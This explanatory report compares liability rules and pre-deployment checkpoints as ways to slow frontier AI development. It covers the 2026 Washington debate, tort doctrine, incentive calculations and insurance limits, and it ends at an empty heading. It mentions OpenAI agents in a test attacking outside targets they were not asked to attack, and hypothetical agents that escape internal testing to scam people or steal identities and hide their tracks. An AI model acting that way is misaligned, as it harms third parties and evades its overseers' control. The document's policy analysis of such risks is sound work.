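# Liability versus pre-deployment checkpoints as tools for pacing frontier AI development

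## The two tools and the 2026 dispute over which should slow AI development

Frontier developers, or labs, are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which they build or use more capable models, without stopping development. A company can pace itself, but if it doesn't want to, or fears that its rivals won't, a government can slow it with two main kinds of law. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, which victims usually enforce by suing afterwards. A checkpoint is a point that a developer may not pass until a test is done, an approval is given or a waiting period ends.

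A checkpoint applies before any harm happens, while liability applies afterward and so slows a developer only to the extent that the developer expects to pay damages. Lawyers and economists have long compared the two in other industries, and Sarel extends the comparison to AI in *Restraining ChatGPT*. Sarel considers whether to govern AI by public regulation, lawsuits or a mixture, and whether a company should be held liable only if it was at fault. In September 2026 the choice between regulation and lawsuits became a political dispute in Washington, in which people on both sides used several legal terms rather loosely.

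### The legal terms

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can claim damages (money to make up for the loss). For example, a cook might be burned when the lid flies off a pressure cooker bought from a shop. The cook has no contract with the manufacturer, but can still sue it if the injury is a tort.

What the cook must prove depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, the manufacturer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, for example by skipping a test of the lid lock that other manufacturers run. Under strict liability, the cook need only show that the cooker caused the burn, and the manufacturer pays no matter how careful it was. American courts mostly reserve strict liability in its pure form for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

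A cooker would normally come under product liability, which makes a manufacturer or seller liable for harm caused by a defective product. The cook has to show that the cooker itself was defective, perhaps because its lock was cracked when it left the factory or because its design lets the lid open under pressure. The manufacturer's care is no defence if the lock was cracked. For a design defect, many American courts consider what a reasonable manufacturer would have done, much as they would in a negligence case. So a politician who calls for "product liability" has not yet specified how careful a company must be to avoid paying damages.

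With AI there is an earlier puzzle, whether a model counts as a product at all. American courts have not settled it. The European Union has: Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that from 9 December 2026 its rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. (A claimant there still has to show a defect, as the cook does.)

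A checkpoint for the cooker would be an inspector who must approve the design before any cookers leave the factory. The inspector can act before anyone is burned and without proving anything in court, but inspection delays safe cookers too and can be wrong. For an AI model, the inspection could come before training, before public release, or before internal use, meaning the developer's own use of the model, including to build its successor.

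A legislature can also adopt both tools. If a cooker passes inspection and still burns someone, the law must then settle whether that person can sue over a design the government approved. Much of the 2026 dispute was about this question, though few participants stated it explicitly.

### Hawley and Marcus in 2023

Three years before the 2026 dispute, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, both called for a checkpoint. They were among the witnesses at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, and the committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) is the official record. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could take the licence away. He also proposed specific tests that a model must pass before deployment and audits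 by independent experts. Marcus leaned towards something like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. A developer would have to argue that the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would review the argument.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was doubtful. He said agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate. This is usually called capture, which means bending a public rule or institution to serve the companies it governs. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked, as quoted in his office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing*. He had in mind a federal statute giving anyone harmed by AI the right to sue, alone or in a class action. Altman answered that he thought people could already sue under other laws, and that clearer laws would definitely be good.

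Marcus objected that the plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and would be too slow. Hawley asked whether it would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways it would, because litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat of litigation is itself a powerful tool, and asked how IBM, which also had a witness at the table, would like to face a $100 billion suit. Marcus said he was not asking to take lawsuits away but was worried about gaps in the law. He cited mass-produced misinformation and the uncertainty over whether chatbots are covered by Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

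Marcus only partly answered Hawley. Hawley's point was about deterrence, which can work long before any judgment, so a ten-year lawsuit may still restrain a company that expects to lose it. Marcus's remark about delay does not really answer that, but his remark about gaps does, since a company that doubts whether any law applies to it has little to fear from the courts, fast or slow. Hawley himself went beyond lawsuits later that year, when his office's *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* listed a licensing system among his proposals.

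### September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that summer, during a test, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets they had not been asked to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside each developer, coordinating standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments where possible. Altman and Elon Musk backed him, but President Trump did not.

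David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI czar until March and still co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered the same day. He had been sparring with Amodei since at least August, when he compared Amodei's ideas to the state offices that issue driving licences, according to the headline of Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Sacks now told the labs that, since they were the frontier, they could go ahead and agree not to build superintelligence if they thought it too dangerous. But he objected to their seeking concessions in return. He told them not to pretend that they needed a suspension of antitrust law, which bars competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. His next sentence, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, framed the rest of the debate: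 "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability."

Sacks's argument favored lawsuits over rules, but he left some room for rules. In a Bloomberg interview two days later, reported in Chinese by 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he said the country should have some transparency and auditing standards, provided the auditors were truly independent of the companies. He also agreed with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, that AI companies should answer for unsafe products in court. In October he said some ideas in a safety bill that Anthropic had drafted could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

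Part of the disagreement was about how dangerous AI is. Sacks told CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Someone who expects AI to cause ordinary accidents has good reason to trust ordinary lawsuits. Amodei worried that damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars within a year and keep growing.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI's creators liable for what they build, and that the government should not give the labs "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for" (Bracken 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He repeated the charge on CNBC six days later, saying that the labs could slow down any time they wanted to and that the government would not be their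 liability shield (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). A liability shield is a law that removes or limits a company's exposure to lawsuits.

In a post on X on 17 September, Hawley mocked the idea of rewarding AI executives with an antitrust exemption and proposed making them liable for whatever their bots do. Marcus agreed with him. In an essay published the same day, *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) complained that Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale were treating a sound case for liability as a case against regulation. He argued that aviation has both and that commercial flying would not be safe without regulation at many levels. He also quoted Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who listed cars, medicines and financial services as other industries that combine government standards, verification, incident reporting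 and liability.

The examples show that the two tools can coexist, but not how much of aviation's safety comes from each, or whether the combination would slow an industry whose products change every few months. Marcus goes too far when he writes that liability is pointless without the right regulation, because a court can find a company negligent under existing law without any AI statute. Sacks had objected to an approval process that *supersedes* product liability, and someone could share that objection while still supporting aircraft inspections.

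### What the labs had asked for

In the disputed sentence of his essay, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, though officials spoke as if the labs had offered to slow down in exchange for immunity from lawsuits. Wright (2026) quotes the sentence in full in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*. Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between competitors. The waiver would protect the companies from a charge of collusion, but a person harmed by a model could sue as before. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company did not currently believe a waiver was necessary.

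Bessent's phrase fits a bill that OpenAI supported in Illinois earlier in 2026 much better. Wright says the bill, SB 3444, would have spared developers liability for "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. That was a request for large protections from lawsuits, but it came from one company, in one state, months before anyone tied it to a slowdown. It is not among the three steps that Amodei set out in September.

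Sacks accused them of wanting an approval process. Altman had asked for one in 2023, but he had also welcomed clearer grounds for lawsuits, so he was not then offering approval as a replacement for liability. Amodei's nearest equivalent was a plan for governments to require every frontier developer to have embedded evaluators, who would confirm that the company had taken adequate time to make its models safe. That is fairly close to a checkpoint, but the plan did not say that passing it would protect a company in court. Sacks had therefore identified a real danger in how such a law might be written, but he attributed it to people who had not proposed it.

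### The law in force

Washington's immediate response was an accord that used neither tool. Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed it on 29 September to address what the White House called super intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises it as leaving the labs to police themselves. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining federal legislation whose principles included legal limits on speed.

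The binding American rules specific to frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish the safety framework they follow and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Amodei pointed out, in a post that The Code archived, that the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties and a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois's SB 315, which is separate from the liability bill that OpenAI supported, also takes effect in 2027 and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

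None of these duties amounts to a checkpoint. Developers must publish, report and, in Illinois, admit auditors, but these duties do not let a state official hold back a model while deciding whether to approve it. New York caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is very little compared with what a frontier model costs to build. The laws may do more for liability than for approval, since a company that breaks its own published safety framework gives a future plaintiff useful evidence.

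Ordinary tort law, which Sacks was relying on, backs up the state statutes, but opinions differ on whether it is ready for AI. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that judges and state governments lack the technical expertise to apply it consistently to AI, and that the industry's norms are still too new for courts to rely on. LawAI, a research institute, replies that Frazier underestimates both the limits of federal regulation and the particular strengths of liability, which it considers the best tool for many AI harms.

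Choosing between the tools, or combining them sensibly, requires knowing how each changes a developer's incentives when a new model is nearly ready and a rival may be ahead. Bessent assumed that a company that has to pay for damage will be careful, which is plausible when the harm is a burned cook and much less obvious when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. The choice also depends on the mistakes each tool allows and who bears them. An inspector can let a dangerous model through or hold a safe one back, a court can blame the wrong company or none, and each mistake harms different people. The risk of capture by industry matters too. Hawley in 2023 treated it as a problem with agencies, but the Illinois liability bill is a reason to ask whether lawsuits are any safer from it, because a company that can lobby a regulator can also lobby the legislature that decides who may sue.

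## How liability changes a developer's decision to release or wait

Bessent's claim that a company will be careful if it has to pay for damage rests on a fairly simple calculation. Suppose a developer has finished training a model and must choose between releasing it now and spending a few more months on tests and safeguards. Let B be what the developer gains by releasing now, mostly revenue and a lead over its rivals. Let H be the cost of the harm that the model might cause, and dp the amount by which waiting would lower the probability of that harm. On average, waiting prevents harm worth dp × H, so society gains from the wait when

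dp × H > B

The developer makes a different comparison. By waiting it gives up the whole of B, but it saves only the damages that it would otherwise have paid. If it expects to pay for a share q of the harm, it waits only when

q × dp × H > B

In a hypothetical case, releasing now is worth $500 million, a possible harm would cost $100 billion, and waiting would cut the probability of that harm from 1% to 0.4%. Waiting would then prevent an average of $600 million of harm (0.006 × $100 billion), leaving society $100 million better off. A developer that expected to pay for all of the harm would wait, but one that expected to pay for half would release, because waiting would save it only $300 million in damages. The developer breaks even when it expects to pay for 500/600, or about 83%, of the harm.

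The break-even share is this high only because waiting is just slightly better than releasing in this example. The share equals B divided by dp × H, so it falls as waiting becomes more worthwhile. If waiting prevented $3 billion of harm instead, a developer that expected to pay for a fifth of it would wait. A liability rule that makes developers pay for slightly less than the full harm therefore leads to the wrong decision mainly in close cases, where the mistake costs society relatively little. The mistakes can be much larger when developers expect to pay for only a small share. At q = 0.1, where the developer expects to pay for a tenth of the harm, it releases unless waiting would prevent more than $5 billion of harm.

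The developer also has to estimate dp itself and may get it wrong. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, compare the problem to the winner's curse, in which auctions tend to go to whoever has most overestimated the prize. The companies keenest to release will be those that judge their models safest, perhaps wrongly. A developer that puts dp at 0.3 percentage points when it is actually 0.6 will release even if it expects to pay for all the harm.

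### Why developers expect to pay for less than the full harm

Small gaps in liability add up quickly. Suppose that the victims of 90% of the harm sue, that 90% of those prove the model caused it, and that 90% of those prove the developer was careless. The developer then pays for about 73% of the harm. In the example, waiting would save it only $437 million, so it releases.

Some victims never sue because they don't know there is anyone to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses a model to steal a person's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. Other victims lose too little for their case to be worth a lawyer's time, or are spread across many jurisdictions. Some harms, such as interference in an election, give no particular person a claim.

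A victim who sues must trace the injury back to the developer. Another company may have fine-tuned the model (given it extra training for a particular job), a third may have built it into an agent, and a user may have given the agent its instructions. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported in October that few precedents settle who pays or how careful a developer has to be.

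Under negligence the victim must also prove a lack of care, and the developer holds most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, considers this an impossible burden. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, however, expects that victims of outrageous model behavior will usually be able to find enough evidence to reach a jury. But gathering that evidence is expensive and the outcome is uncertain, which lowers the settlement a victim can get and deters some people from suing.

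If a criminal deliberately used the model to cause harm, say by writing a computer worm, the developer can also argue that the criminal caused the damage. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts now tend to accept this defence only if the misuse was unforeseeable, which labs would struggle to claim because they have publicly warned about so many kinds of misuse. But foreseeability is a flexible concept, and some courts have shielded gun manufacturers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because the judges thought such liability would be bad for society.

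A victim who signed no contract can still sue the developer and win, but the developer's business customers may have agreed to reimburse it. The victim gets paid, but q falls. A large, well-informed customer would demand a lower price in return, so the developer would still bear part of the cost. A small customer may not know what it is taking on, and it can do little to test or repair the model.

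In the example, of course, the developer must also be able to find $100 billion.

### Negligence and strict liability

Strict liability raises q because the victim does not have to prove carelessness. It also changes how much the developer saves by waiting. For the same developer, the expected harm is $1 billion if it releases now and $400 million if it waits. This example assumes that every victim sues and can prove whatever the law requires.

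| Rule | Expected damages if it releases now | Expected damages if it waits | Saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1 billion | $400 million | $600 million |
| Negligence, if reasonable care includes the wait | $600 million to $1 billion | $0 | $600 million to $1 billion |
| Negligence, if reasonable care doesn't include the wait | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The middle row gives a range because victims must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented their injury. Some accidents would have happened even if the developer had waited, and courts may or may not be able to tell which.

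Negligence liability can give a developer as strong a reason to wait as strict liability does, or a stronger one, if judges and juries think a careful company would have waited. If they don't, it gives the developer no reason to wait. Courts look closely at what other companies do when deciding what a careful company would do. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer that skips a test its rivals run risks being found negligent. If none of its rivals waits, the plaintiff has to persuade a court that the whole industry is careless, which is possible but hard.

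But industry custom can change. If the labs slowed down together, as Amodei asked, a company that released early would start to look careless. Negligence law would then help sustain the slowdown, although it would do little to start one.

Negligence and strict liability also differ in how they affect what the economist Steven Shavell called activity level, which is how much of something people do, as distinct from how carefully they do it. Suppose a developer runs every customary test before each release, but each release still carries $400 million in expected harm. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for that remaining harm. Under strict liability, it expects to pay for it, so it drops any release that would earn less than $400 million. Strict liability can therefore slow releases even when every developer is careful.

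### Weil's comparison with dynamite

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that negligence courts won't ask whether a developer should have released its model. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil applies the same reasoning to GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released when he wrote. If OpenAI did all the standard safety training and testing, and someone still got round the safeguards and ran a massive internet scam, the company would probably not be liable, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards might fail.

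Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI development, as they already do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. These activities count as "abnormally dangerous" because they are uncommon and can put other people at serious risk even when done carefully. Weil thinks frontier AI belongs in this category because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. A developer could follow every best practice and still release a model that helps a terrorist build a weapon. The responsible choice may then be to hold the model back until safety techniques improve, and strict liability gives the developer a financial reason to do so.

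Weil responds to concerns about innovation by arguing that expected damages slow a release only when they begin to rival its benefits, which is when society should want it slowed. This is roughly the formula's result with q set to 1. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) adds that lawsuits can work while people still disagree about how dangerous AI is. A regulator must set an acceptable level of risk in advance, whereas damages depend on the harm that actually occurs, so strict liability should cost the labs very little if Sacks is right that the alarm is a panic.

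This is a strong argument for a legislature to consider, but it is weaker as a prediction of what judges will do. Before they call an activity abnormally dangerous, judges consider how valuable it is to society and how far care can reduce the risk, and van der Merwe and colleagues find them quite hesitant to add new activities to the category. Judges also usually decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object once it has sold or otherwise given up the object. That would be a serious obstacle to strict liability where a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, but less of an obstacle where the model stays on the developer's own servers.

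Weil acknowledges that liability does not solve some problems. Safety research benefits every lab, so each has reason to spend too little on it, even if it expects to pay for its own accidents. A company can also add to the danger without causing an injury that a court could trace to it, for example by publishing technical details that help its rivals catch up, which pushes the leaders to rush.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

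The most serious economic objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for a model's harms without collecting all of its benefits. Suppose releasing a model now instead of waiting would be worth $500 million to the developer and bring other people $300 million of benefits they don't pay it for, perhaps through better medicines or more secure software, but would also cause $600 million of harm. The developer ought to release, because the total benefit of $800 million exceeds the harm. Under strict liability, however, it would wait, because the damages would exceed its own $500 million gain. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, fears that stricter rules would suppress useful releases in this way. He prefers negligence partly because a court can count benefits to everyone when it decides whether a developer acted reasonably.

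The objection depends on courts weighing an activity's wider benefits against its risks, and Weil's SUV example is the best reply to it. If judges never ask whether a trip was worthwhile, they are leaving that decision to the driver. The developer's B may also be too large rather than too small, because part of what a developer gains by releasing first is business taken from a rival, which is no gain to society. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is bigger for frontier models.

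Ramakrishnan's argument about the scope of the law is stronger. Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today, and it covers almost any activity that puts others at foreseeable risk. Product liability generally requires a product that someone has sold or distributed, so it would miss many cases in which a model causes damage during internal use or someone steals its weights. This gap matters for pacing because much of the current worry concerns models that developers use to build other models. Negligence already covers all of these cases, provided that someone suffers the kind of injury that negligence law compensates.

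That proviso leaves a gap that Ramakrishnan calls the remedial black hole. Negligence law mostly protects people from physical injury and property damage, and covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a careless developer's AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone, although a human who did the same would have committed a tort. Ramakrishnan would let courts borrow from the law on deliberate wrongs, so that developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be torts or crimes if a person took them.

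He would also make carelessness easier to prove. A victim who showed that a model had plainly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a child to commit suicide, could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. The jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction, but wouldn't have to. A more aggressive version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Either change would raise q while leaving a careful developer a defence.

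Neither would fix what Ramakrishnan considers the worst side effect of lawsuits. A developer that searches for dangers in its model, and writes down what it finds, may be producing evidence for a future plaintiff. The legally safest course may be to search less. The developer would then have a worse estimate of dp in the formula, and so would everyone who relies on it to find risks. In a 2024 article, Ramakrishnan, van der Merwe and Anderljung suggested strict liability as one possible remedy, since a company that pays regardless of fault has less to fear from a record of what it knew. By 2026 Ramakrishnan had concluded that no change in the liability rules would be enough. One likely reason is that a record of a known danger also helps a victim prove that the model caused the injury, which matters under any rule.

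Ramakrishnan ends by calling for regulation before harm occurs, in which officials or independent experts check that developers look for risks and deal with them. Sacks could quote him to support a claim about how far existing law reaches, but not the claim that it is sufficient.

### Ball's objection to paying for users' misuse

Ramakrishnan worries about benefits that developers can't collect. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, worries that developers will be held liable for harms their customers cause. He expects AI to become a foundation for the rest of the economy, as railways, telephone networks, electricity and the internet did. America has largely protected the companies that provided them from lawsuits over what their customers did. An electricity company pays if its badly maintained line burns down a house, but not if a customer uses the power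 to commit a crime. Ball argues that if models take part in most of the world's intelligent work, no company could bear the risk of everything its customers do with them.

One of his examples is a struggling business that rents AI sales agents from a startup, which built them on a large lab's model. The managers tell the agents to be more aggressive, and a few of them make defamatory claims about competitors. Any of the three companies might be at fault, but the plaintiff will sue the one with the most money, which is probably the lab. The lab's lawyers will have to admit in court that it can't fully predict its model's behavior and that it had published warnings about such risks. The jurors will see the injured person, but not the millions of people who each benefit a little from the technology. If the lab loses, the judge's reasoning becomes national AI policy without a vote.

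In terms of the formula, Ball fears that q will exceed 1. Suppose that waiting would prevent only $400 million of harm, so the developer ought to release for its $500 million gain. If juries often charge it for other people's wrongs, it may expect to pay one and a half times the harm its own model causes (q = 1.5). It then waits, because the $600 million it expects to pay in damages exceeds its gain from releasing.

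Ball would still hold a company liable if a model it was testing internally escaped and began to scam people. That concession covers some of the events that alarmed Amodei. It also fits a case Weil describes, in which a user asks an agent to start a profitable online business, and the agent decides to steal people's identities and hides its tracks. The user hasn't misused the agent, so a rule against liability for misuse wouldn't excuse the developer. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would make the developer liable in such a case if the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and if neither the user nor any company in between intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

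They disagree most about deliberate misuse, where the comparison with electricity is weakest. A power company can't tell a burglar's drill from a carpenter's, but a lab that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, check who its users are and cut them off. Ramakrishnan calls these protections decidedly imperfect but substantial. They cost money, and a lab with no liability for misuse has less reason to pay for them. The criminal usually can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe, so if the lab is exempt too, the threat of damages deters neither of them. LawAI similarly warned in a published statement to US senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal uses of AI.

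Ball's argument is the stronger one for everyday misuse like the defamation case, where the harm is modest and the customer who gave the bad instruction can pay damages. It is much less persuasive for a homemade pathogen. A law could treat the two kinds of misuse differently.

### Laws and bills in late 2026

The new European rules on software, which Constantin contrasts with the American debate, come from the Product Liability Directive. The directive raises q by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence, and by letting them presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. It also prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to avoid what it owes an injured person. But a manufacturer can generally avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, which is an awkward exception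 for a technology that its own makers don't fully understand.

The directive covers much less than the phrase "strict liability for software" suggests. Only individuals, or those who take over their claims, such as heirs and insurers, can claim compensation. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive doesn't compensate them for property used exclusively for work, data used professionally, the defective product itself, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. It also doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

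Companies cannot bring claims under the directive. If an AI agent shut down a thousand firms for a week, they would have to rely on contracts and each country's ordinary tort law to recover their lost income. A developer worried mainly about a cyberattack on businesses could therefore treat the directive's contribution to q as close to zero. The directive could matter a good deal in cases where a chatbot drives a user to self-harm.

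In Washington, lawmakers from both parties proposed legislation on liability for AI agents. On 1 October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy had introduced a bill making the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Six days later, Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by their agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

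Third parties are a sensible group to start with because they lack the leverage that customers have over a developer. A stranger whose bank account an agent has emptied can't take their business elsewhere, as a harmed customer can. Trahan's text is a discussion draft, circulated for comment. Its prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The party plans to pursue both tools in January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which lists company liability and independent testing of advanced models among its plans.

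The fullest version of Weil's approach is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm (ARCH) Act*, a July 2026 model bill for state legislatures. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and make their developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Such harm means at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Deaths and injuries can come from one event or accumulate over twelve months. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported also used a threshold of 100 deaths, but to define harms for which developers would not have to pay.

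The act would hold liable only companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and have a model capable of causing such a catastrophe. It exempts startups that build on someone else's model, ordinary users and universities, though other laws would still apply to them. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them, and the developers would divide the cost among themselves. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by modified copies.

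The rule would address most of the leaks in q to some extent. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. A developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own, which California law already forbids, as Ramakrishnan notes. Contracts that make customers reimburse a developer for this liability would be void. The rule would also cover internal use, because it applies to any catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes, without requiring a sale.

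It is somewhat unclear whether the bill covers misuse. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), uses help with a bioweapon as its leading example, which suggests that the drafters mean to cover misuse. But the bill has no express rule on when a criminal's choice breaks the chain of causation for a model that stays on the developer's servers, so judges would probably have to decide.

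The high threshold answers part of Ball's objection, since a lab wouldn't face strict liability for every defamatory sales call. It also means the act wouldn't help victims of an accident that kills 20 people, unless enough other harm occurred within the year. They would still have to sue for negligence or under product liability. Courts have applied product liability rules inconsistently to software, according to the findings in a companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026).

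Under the ARCH Act, a developer would be legally liable for nearly all the harm from the largest disasters, where victims can prove causation. But the Act doesn't require the developer to hold enough money or insurance to pay. A company worth $50 billion that owes $100 billion can pay at most half, and in the release-or-wait example that shortfall alone would lead it to release.

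## Harms too large to pay for, and what insurance can do

Economists call a company judgment-proof when it owes, or is likely to owe, more in damages than it can pay. Steven Shavell analysed the problem in 1986. A company can't lose more than it has, so once the possible damages exceed its assets, a larger disaster would cost it no more.

The hypothetical developer in the release-or-wait example might cause $100 billion of harm but has only $50 billion to pay with. Waiting would lower the probability of that harm by 0.6 percentage points, so it would reduce the developer's expected payout by at most $300 million (0.006 × $50 billion). Releasing now is worth $500 million, so the developer releases even if every victim sues and wins.

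The limit also weakens the incentive to make a disaster smaller. If an emergency shutdown system could cut the harm from $100 billion to $60 billion, the developer would save nothing by installing it, because either sum would bankrupt it.

### Which developers could pay

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered which developers could survive a $20 billion bill. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many startups probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were in between, with little cash to spare but a fair chance of raising more from investors. Trout had previously argued that judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem, and was surprised to conclude that it wasn't.

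That conclusion depends heavily on the $20 billion figure, which is Trout's estimate of the most that one company can insure, not of how much harm AI could do. Amodei feared damage in the hundreds of billions. On the other hand, Trout used early 2025 valuations of $300 billion for OpenAI and $60 billion for Anthropic. Both companies have grown since, which makes them harder to bankrupt.

When a lab goes bankrupt, its investors lose the whole value of the company, including the future profits they hoped for, but its victims collect only what its remaining assets sell for. Trout points out that a young lab's assets are mostly algorithms, know-how and staff, and the staff can leave for a rival because California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. The threat of bankruptcy could therefore deter a lab quite well, even though an actual bankruptcy might leave victims with very little.

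Trout also doubts that Altman or Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This is a guess about two people, but if it is right, liability has a bigger problem than companies' limited assets, because the people in charge care more about winning the race than about the money they might lose.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

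No company could pay for the worst outcomes. If a catastrophe killed everyone or destroyed the legal system, no lawsuit could follow. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil also counts a disaster as too large to pay for if the courts would survive it but the damages would bankrupt the company long before it had paid them, as they would if a million people died.

His remedy is to charge developers for these risks when something smaller goes wrong. If a model did a modest amount of harm in a way that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages, which are damages above the victim's loss. In simplified form, the amount would be

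near-miss damages = (probability of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe) ÷ probability of near miss

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. If the release also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss, damages of $100 billion for the near miss would restore the developer's incentive to take care, because a 1% chance of paying $100 billion is also an expected loss of $1 billion.

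But a developer with $50 billion couldn't pay that bill either. It would expect to pay only $500 million, half of what it should. The remedy works better when near misses are common, because the damages for each one can then be smaller. If the chance of a near miss is 1 in 10, the damages fall to $10 billion, which this developer could pay, but if the chance is 1 in 1,000, they rise to $1 trillion.

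Juries would have to estimate the probabilities after hearing experts from both sides. They would decide how much risk the developer should have seen in that particular model at release, which is easier than judging the danger of AI in general. Weil isn't too worried about mistakes, since a developer responds to the award it expects on average, and random errors would roughly cancel out. That is a little optimistic for probabilities this small. If one expert estimates 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 100,000, the award would be $100 billion under the first estimate and $10 billion under the second, and the jury may have little evidence for choosing between them.

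American law would also have to change. Weil acknowledges that courts currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits their size relative to the victim's compensation. The Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will stand. A near miss that did $50 million of damage would usually support less than $500 million in punitive damages, far below $100 billion. A legislature could remove the need to prove recklessness, but not the constitutional limit. Judges may consider the harm that was likely as well as the harm that happened, which allows for larger awards, though probably not $100 billion.

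### Whether near misses come first

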